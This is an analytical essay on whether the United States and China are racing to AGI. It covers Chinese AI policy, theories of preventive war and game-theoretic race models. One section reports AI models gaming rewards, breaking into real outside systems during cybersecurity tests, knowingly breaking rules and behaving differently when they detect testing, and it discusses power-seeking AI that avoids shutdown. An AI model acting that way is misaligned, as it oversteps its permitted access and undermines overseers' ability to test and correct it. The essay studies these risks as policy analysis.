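China's main AI programme, the AI+ initiative, aims to spread the use of AI rather than to build AGI. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025 to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Its best-known targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government racing to AGI would presumably care more about how capable its best model was.

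The Fudan analysts think Washington increasingly worries that China could be the first to use AI throughout its economy, even if it doesn't build the most powerful model. Fudan is a Chinese state university, and the account flatters Chinese policy, but the figures it cites from Stanford's 2026 AI Index are consistent with it. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, a poor guide to whether a model can do AI research. Private investment in AI was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China, though this leaves out state money, which matters more in China. If the goal is adoption, a cheap model that is nearly as good may be all that China needs.

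Beijing's response to the H200 offer is harder to reconcile with a race. Nvidia had delivered none of the approved chips by late May, partly because of the Chinese government. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Beijing had deliberately slowed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether American chips would deepen China's dependence. Chinese companies wanted the computing power, but security officials saw the chips as a stopgap at most. The American requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing added to fears of tampering.

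If Chinese leaders expected AGI to decide the competition within two or three years, they would have had a strong reason to take every chip they could get. Their hesitation to do so is weaker evidence against a longer race, because leaders who expected the competition to last until 2040 might well accept a shortage now to protect China's own chip industry.

Chinese regulators have been planning for a loss of control over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China first described such a scenario in a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from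 improper behaviour. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

These measures show concern about control, but like the American accord they do not limit the pace of development. Lee expects Beijing to write stricter rules for AI agents while pushing their deployment, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

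China's AI laboratories sound more like American ones than its government does. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post by jacquesthibs on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, in the sense of AI that can do a person's job, but not superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond people that whoever built it would dominate the world. Some executives have gone further. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

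### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could even threaten human survival.

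The warning comes at the end of a passage about deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the essay is about other problems, such as poor countries' lack of computing power and the slowness of international negotiations. Qing complains that "individual countries" have split the AI supply chain with export controls and eroded trust between the major powers. The essay recommends leaving room for industry to experiment, setting safety limits that nobody may cross, and beginning international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, but it does not call for slowing AI down.

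Some readers see a shift in policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qing presents the recommendations as following from a July speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated the warning on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November, so the editors evidently meant to print it.

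Others take it as the journal's own view. A theory journal can publish an idea without committing any ministry to act on it. The wording is also less definite in Chinese than in English. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the term for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a "burst of intelligence", which need not involve AI improving itself.

On policy, the cautious reading is safer, since the essay announces no new measure. But the idea was not new to the Chinese state. For two years regulators had been writing about a loss of control, and Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing's safety framework also warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. The essay is better understood as a prominent endorsement of an existing worry.

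Even if China's leaders really changed their minds about AGI, that would not settle whether China will race. A leader who believes that an intelligence explosion could kill everyone has a reason to slow down, but he also has a reason to hurry if he believes it could give the United States control of the world. Aschenbrenner's essay shows how someone can believe both.

### Whether China is racing

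In October 2026, a month before the *Qiushi* essay, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They argue that Beijing is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there before the United States. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, as saying that the idea that China is locked in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

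Chinese laboratories often publish their model weights, which supports this view. A company that gives away its best model is not acting as if that model will decide who rules the world, although free models also help a company that is behind win users.

There is also some weaker evidence that China is racing to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The laboratories' interest in self-improving systems matters too, because a company could start an intelligence explosion without a government plan for one. The qualification "at least in public" is important because governments can keep such projects secret. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew about it until the United States bombed Hiroshima, so Beijing's silence doesn't show whether it has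 a secret project. But a secret project would still need a great many chips, and China has few to spare.

There is much better evidence that each country reacts to the other. Lee describes how Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, then began to worry that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could pose serious risks to critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security in all areas. In Washington, Bessent has said that keeping the lead over China is "of utmost importance".

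The United States and China are competing closely and watching each other, but only the US government regularly describes the competition as a race with a winner. Neither country has made AGI the declared goal of a national programme. For now, the belief that whoever builds AGI first will take everything is much more common among American politicians, companies and commentators than in Chinese policy.

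### How talk of a race can start one

That difference may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Suppose Chinese leaders care mainly about adoption and regard AGI as a distant prospect. They then hear American leaders say that whoever wins AI wins, and read in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage. Even if they doubt this, the safe response is to spend more on frontier AI as long as they think Washington believes it and might act on it. American advocates of racing can then cite that spending as proof that they were right.

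Something similar happened with missiles in the late 1950s, when American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, partly in response, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

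Technology companies stand to gain from warnings of an AI gap, as the air force did from warnings of a missile gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the industry, which knows more about AI than the officials it lobbies. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also benefit Meta. Some of the people giving these warnings no doubt believe what they say, and they could still turn out to be right.

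Actions, like talk of a race, can spur a rival on. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* argues that American export controls produced a "coalescence of effort" in the Chinese chip industry that would not otherwise have existed. Rivals can also misread restraint. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter chip controls for years, so the newspaper's suspicion is understandable.

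### Competition between American companies

An American laboratory's most dangerous competitor is usually another American laboratory. Anthropic estimated that in May 2026 American models were several months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that paused for six weeks would therefore fall behind its domestic competitors well before a Chinese one caught up. This domestic pressure predates much of the talk about China. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, managers at Google declared a "code red" because they feared ChatGPT would hurt its search business.

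Competition between American companies currently seems to speed up AI development more than rivalry with China does, although nobody has measured the two pressures against each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably move almost as fast if China abandoned AI, because they would still compete for customers, researchers and investors. If the American companies all agreed to the same limit on their pace while China carried on, progress at the frontier would slow until Chinese laboratories caught up.

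Rivalry with China also makes the companies' competition harder to regulate. Amodei, Musk and Altman all said in September that the industry should slow down, but none of them could slow down much alone without falling behind the other two. A law binding all of them could solve that problem. Trump cited China as his reason for refusing such a law, saying that those who wanted a slowdown were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

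A lead would also make such a law possible. The United States could slow its own companies without an agreement with Beijing, but only for about as long as it was ahead.

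## How a national push could lead to war or loss of control

A country that expects to fall behind in AI may attack its rival while it still can, and one determined to stay ahead may build AI that it cannot control. Either could happen even if both governments are rational and neither wants a disaster.

### Why a shift in power can start a war

Wars between rational leaders are harder to explain than they look, because fighting destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. For example, if one country has an 80% chance of winning a war over some territory, both would usually do better to divide the territory roughly 80 to 20 without fighting.

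Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why leaders might fail to reach a peaceful settlement. They may have private knowledge of their own strength or resolve, and reasons to lie about it. Or they may agree on all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which political scientists call a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

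Nobody could enforce an American promise not to exploit a lead in AGI. So if Chinese leaders expected AGI to make the United States far stronger within two years, they might prefer to fight now, while their chances were better.

In Fearon's account, the declining country fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Assurances of goodwill do little to help, because it can have this fear while understanding its rival's intentions perfectly well. The fear is about what the stronger country will be able to demand, whoever governs it by then.

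Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let *d* be the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

For example, suppose the two sides have equal chances of winning a war today, but the rising side's chance will soon be 90%. A war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. If the declining side fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80%, which is 40% of the total. If it waits, the rising side could expect 72% from a war (90% of 80%) and will not settle for less, which leaves 28% for the declining side, so the declining side fights now. But if a war would destroy 40% of what is at stake, the declining side can expect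 30% from fighting now and 46% from waiting, so it does not fight.

The speed of a power shift matters because the rising side can try to keep the peace by making concessions while it is still weak. If power shifts slowly, a small concession each year may be enough. If it shifts all at once, the rising side could give up everything it has this year and still not make up for the decades of weakness its rival expects to face. An intelligence explosion would therefore be more dangerous than AI that spread gradually through the economy, even if both ended with the same balance of power.

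Powell's condition is also somewhat reassuring. A country's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, so the condition can never hold if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy that much. A leader who expected any attack to lead to such a war would have no reason to attack, however fast the rival's AI was improving.

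But a leader might expect to get away with a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack on data centres, without starting a wider war. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. Leaders might also believe that the rival's AI would soon remove their ability to retaliate, and that this was their last chance to threaten nuclear war. It is doubtful that AI could do this, but the belief alone could make them act.

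### How likely a preventive war is

Germany's behaviour in 1914 shows how fear of a future shift in power can contribute to a war. German leaders saw Russia's army growing and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war, but that the war also needed other causes.

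AI could have the same effect in a crisis over Taiwan. A government that expected to be weaker in a year would have less reason to back down. Taiwan's chip factories raise the stakes, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

They are more doubtful that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme to stop it. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

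A planned preventive war therefore seems unlikely now, largely because few leaders expect a sudden shift in power. Better evidence that an intelligence explosion was possible would make one more likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up military contacts. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

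A rising country can reduce the danger by limiting its own gains. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A country ahead in AI could similarly slow down or share some of its capabilities, but it would have to do so before its rival decided to act.

### Uncertainty and automation

Even if power isn't shifting, two countries can go to war because they disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia did about Japan's recent military reforms, and its spies had learned a lot about Russian weaknesses. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered better terms. But they had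 no reason to take Japan's word, and explaining its plan would have spoiled it.

AI makes this problem worse because it is hard to count and its strengths are hard to demonstrate safely. A government can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it proves that its AI can break into a rival's networks, the rival can repair the flaw. Secret hacking adds to the uncertainty because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

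Fearon suggests in his 2025 essay that this last effect could also help keep the peace, because generals who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems should have less confidence in any complicated attack. He expects this to work if both sides have similar abilities. If one side could reliably find and remove its enemy's software while disabling the enemy's communications, it would have more reason to attack.

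A surprise attack would be especially tempting if AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would do even better by shooting the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. He doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme beliefs about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More often, such beliefs leave fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

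A race could also take decisions away from people. If one side's weapons react in seconds, the other side has a reason to automate its own. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to one another and do serious harm before anyone can intervene. He thinks competition will put armed forces at too great a disadvantage if they are much more cautious than their rivals.

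The most dangerous step would be to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have said they will not do this. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all nuclear powers would keep to such a limit, and they think automation might appeal most to weaker countries that were falling behind. AI could make calmer decisions than frightened people do, but an enemy might manipulate it, or it might misunderstand a situation unlike those in its training. According to one scholar they cite, an AI that assumed its opponents were purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

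### A race in which safety costs time

A race could end in disaster without anyone attacking. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to show how this might happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A safety level of 0.7, for example, leaves a 30% risk of disaster.

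The teams' choices depend on their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. Losing the race is then as bad as a disaster, so the weaker team has nothing to lose by abandoning safety, which would give it a score of 1.1. To stay in front, the stronger team must keep its safety level to about 0.4 or less, because 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The risk of disaster is therefore about 60%. It would be 90% if the stronger team's lead were only 0.1, and zero if the lead were 1 or more.

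This supports the argument by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic that a large lead leaves room for caution. But lower enmity has a similar effect. If enmity falls to 0.5, the weaker team would benefit somewhat from the leader's success, so it has something to lose. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8 without being overtaken, and the risk falls from 60% to 20% with the same lead.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a team take more risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and any capability from 0 to 2 is equally likely. With enmity at 1, each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team in the example would choose 0.75, which makes the risk 25% instead of 60%, because it does not know how close its rival is. If the rival were far behind, however, not knowing would increase the risk, since the leader would not realise that it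 could take full precautions and still win.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows both | Risk if each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.1 | 60% | 25% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 42% | 33% |

On average, information about rivals makes this race more dangerous. The risk would be zero if the teams did not know even their own capabilities, since neither could tell whether cutting corners was worthwhile. Adding competitors also raises the risk. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the average risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the model and are not forecasts, but they show why a close race between several bitter rivals is the most dangerous kind. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is lower, sharing information can sometimes be safer than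 secrecy.

### What luck changes

In that model the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed the model so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. They call the strength of this effect "decisiveness". A team whose score is 0.4 higher wins about 60% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 92% of the time if it is 6.

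Teams are more careful when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners improves their chances less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer on balance, except when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the case they plotted, the race is safer with this knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, because the benefit of discovering that the rival's capability is far from one's own outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

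They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests before it loses. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the burden of its own while the other gets part of the benefit. This version seems to fit AI better, since a laboratory in second place could lose control of its systems as easily as the leader.

Nobody has measured how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness was low early in the development of the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be higher when a new technology improves on an existing one. Much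 recent AI fits this description because developers have improved models largely by using more computing power and data. If the race to AGI is therefore highly decisive, openness about capabilities could be risky when the race is close.

However, these models treat the race as a single choice, whereas real competitors can watch each other and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety methods also improve. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to maintain a slow pace. Information about each other's capabilities can therefore encourage rivals to sprint when they are close and have no agreement, but help them hold back if they are trying to.

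A country that falls behind does not always become reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when countries deploy risky technology, finds that a lagging country holds off on deploying it until it catches up if it and its rival are only moderately hostile to each other or if it is not very capable.

### Evidence that control is imperfect

Race models include a probability of disaster but don't explain how one would happen. For AGI, the main worry is that a system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, and capable systems often find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. A system that behaves well in training may also have learned a goal that leads it to behave differently elsewhere. It could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched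 off would help it achieve almost any goal.

Some of this is already visible. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Rendall and colleagues also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

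In Anthropic's cases, people discovered what had happened and could still correct it, so these were not full losses of control. The models were also taking hacking tests, and human error gave them access beyond the tests. But a developer that knew its systems well had failed to contain them. More capable systems could do more harm before anyone noticed a similar mistake.

Another limit of testing as a safeguard is that a model's behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide to how it will act outside them. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. In Anthropic's incidents, models instead treated real systems as part of a test.

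There is less direct evidence that racing causes such failures. Brundage wrote in 2025 that outside testing before a release typically lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. These policies show that the companies expected competition to put pressure on safety, but they don't show that this pressure caused the incidents of 2026.

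### The triple-risk argument

Rendall and colleagues consider these dangers together. A country that races to AGI could be overtaken by its rival or provoke a war, as in earlier arms races, but it could also lose control of what it builds, which is a new danger.

Each risk also makes the others worse. Fear of being overtaken can lead a government to shorten tests and keep its work secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety and gives each more reason to assume the worst about the other. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

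Even if a few laboratories were careful, a less careful one could still cause a disaster for everyone. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41%.

The three parts of the argument are not equally strong. The danger of being overtaken is not specific to racing, because a country that holds back can be overtaken too. This part of the argument therefore depends on how the rival would behave if the country held back. It is strongest if China is not yet racing and loses most of its force if China already is.

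The danger of losing control is different, because an American system that escaped control could be as harmful as a Chinese one. The dispute is over how likely such an escape is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But Rose Hadshar, whose review of the evidence Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none. Someone might still choose to race if they put the chance at one in a thousand, but would need a very good reason if they put it at one in five.

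Fearon doubts that people can usefully define superintelligence and offers no considered view on whether AI could itself become a threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real threat.

### The case for getting there faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that moving faster could make the world safer. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when everyone knows powerful AI is coming but nobody knows how close a rival is. A long, secretive approach to AGI would give countries more time to misjudge each other. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to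 crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an opponent might interpret a blockade or sanctions. Countries would build their own systems but agree on some common methods for testing them. Even if the systems' forecasts only partly agreed, diplomats would have a shared starting point.

Kreps is right that the length of a dangerous period matters. If the chance of a major crisis were 2% a year, the total risk would be about 33% over 20 years but only about 10% over five. Shortening the period helps only if going faster does not make each year much more dangerous. If the yearly chance rose to 8%, the five-year risk would be about 34%, no lower than the 20-year risk at 2%.

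A fast race would probably make each year more dangerous. Powell argues that commitment problems arise from large, rapid shifts in power, and a fast race would compress the same shift into less time, leaving governments fewer chances to bargain over it.

Speed would also leave less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI systems replace one another twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation to help make the next one safe. They would therefore expect to know less about safety at any given level of capability. Faster progress could still help if safety methods improved at the same rate, but a race gives developers little reason to wait for those methods to catch up.

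The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty either. Governments would still want to know whose AGI was better and whether it was about to become superintelligence. They might not trust simulations of a crisis, especially if a rival had supplied some of the assumptions. Fearon notes in his own chapter that there is almost no real test data for rare events such as a war between nuclear powers. It would be very hard to know whether an AGI's forecasts were better than earlier ones or misleading.

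Much also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes it will take 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short even without a faster push, so speeding up would bring little of the benefit Kreps describes and still add to the risks.

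Kreps's proposal also requires governments and companies to be fairly open about their progress, for example by publishing test results and the amount of compute they use. She admits that a country could gain an advantage by staying secretive while its rival opened up. A race would make secrecy more tempting. But most of her measures don't depend on building AGI quickly. The two countries could disclose more about their AI programmes while developing AGI more slowly, which would reduce the uncertainty that worries her and leave more time for safety work.

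## When mutual restraint is in each country's interest

If the United States and China would each rather hold back as long as the other does, the problem is whether they can trust each other to do so. If each would instead gain by racing while the other held back, advocates of racing are right to say, as they often do, that neither can risk holding back, even if both would be safer if they did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed both forms of this security dilemma in 1978.

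### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to AGI or show restraint. Each government scores the outcomes by how much it would like them, after allowing for the dangers of war and accident. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. A country that shows restraint alone gets 0, because its rival may come to dominate it.

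Everything then turns on what a country gets by racing alone. If it gets 3, the game is a trust dilemma:

| Country A's score | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If A's government is sure that B will show restraint, it should do the same, because restraint gives it 4 and racing gives it 3. If it is sure that B will race, it should race too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

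Governments are rarely sure what a rival will do, so let *p* be the probability that B restrains. A's average score is 4*p* if it restrains and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Restraint is better for A when *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that was only 60% confident that its rival would restrain would therefore race, even if both countries wanted mutual restraint.

If racing alone is worth 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

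| Country A's score | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 2 |

A now does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gives an average score of 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint because *p* cannot exceed 1. B reasons in the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when mutual restraint would have given each 4. Trust alone does not help, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would gain by racing.

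Fear of being dominated has a different effect from the temptation to win. If restraining alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the first table would still describe a trust dilemma, but each government would need to be more than 92% confident that the other would restrain itself before choosing to do the same. A government could sincerely want mutual restraint and still race because it slightly suspected that the other would.

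### What catching cheats changes

Countries can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they are likely enough to catch each other cheating. Suppose two countries have agreed not to race. Each gets 4 if both keep the agreement and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability *d* and then races too. A country that cheats can therefore expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement when *d* is more than one-third, so mutual restraint is then stable.

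Detection turns the game into a trust dilemma, so each country still needs some confidence in the other. Better detection reduces the confidence required, because a country that catches the other cheating can start racing and get a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Each government must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will restrain itself if *d* is 50%, but 22% confidence is enough if *d* is 80%.

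This assumes that a country that cheats gains nothing from its head start. If it could still get a payoff of 3 after its rival caught it, *d* would have to exceed one-half.

### Where the scores come from

The scores above are only illustrations. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out what decides which game two equal countries are in. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates, and *c* the harm that acceleration is expected to do to both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

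(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is a country's average gain from accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 25%, that gain is 2. The countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm were 1, and in a trust dilemma if it were 3. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could have the same effect as a greater fear of catastrophe, because it would narrow the gap in value between coming first and coming second.

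Abraham and colleagues also considered countries that choose repeatedly whether to cooperate until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Restraint may therefore be hardest to maintain when it matters most, just before AGI arrives.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, focuses on the chance of losing control of superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, restraint is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50%. If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance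 of doom is well above 50%.

Real rivals can also change speed as they go, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that do. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety methods. Suppose racing adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth if both companies do it, and 10 points to a company's own growth if its rival's speed stays the same. In the simplest version of the model, restraint cannot last if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. Above 10%, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

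Delays in detection matter most in the middle range, where restraint lasts only if companies discover each other's hidden progress soon enough. Above 10%, restraint can last however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments care about more than profit.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. They grant its two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, they argue, a country would have to overcome three barriers to win.

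One barrier to a national project is war between great powers, because a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it didn't grasp what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either, and there would be no need to beat it. It might also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but hiding so much construction, electricity use and hiring would be very hard. If it held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

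Another barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is more likely if superintelligence really does give a decisive advantage, though they do not estimate how likely. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be exceptionally dangerous to lose control of.

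The last barrier is concentration of power. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. To prevent this, the system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. A hurried, secret project would leave little time to work out how to build such a system or whom it should answer to. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

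These barriers make racing alone less attractive. Suppose winning is worth 5, mutual restraint is worth 4, and failing at any barrier is worth 0. If a country has an 80% chance of passing each barrier and the chances are independent, it has about a 51% chance of passing all three. Racing alone is then worth about 2.6, less than mutual restraint, so the game is a trust dilemma. But with a 95% chance at each barrier, racing alone is worth about 4.3, more than mutual restraint, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

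This is a weakness in the argument. Katzke and Futerman write that both countries would prefer restraint if there were a "non-negligible" probability of failure. In the second case the probability of failure is 14%, which is not negligible, yet a country still does better by racing. Their argument therefore holds only if the barriers are high.

In their example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if a country is more than about 11% confident that its rival will also restrain itself, so they think verification could be far from perfect. But these scores assume that racing is disastrous even for a country that races alone, which advocates of racing dispute.

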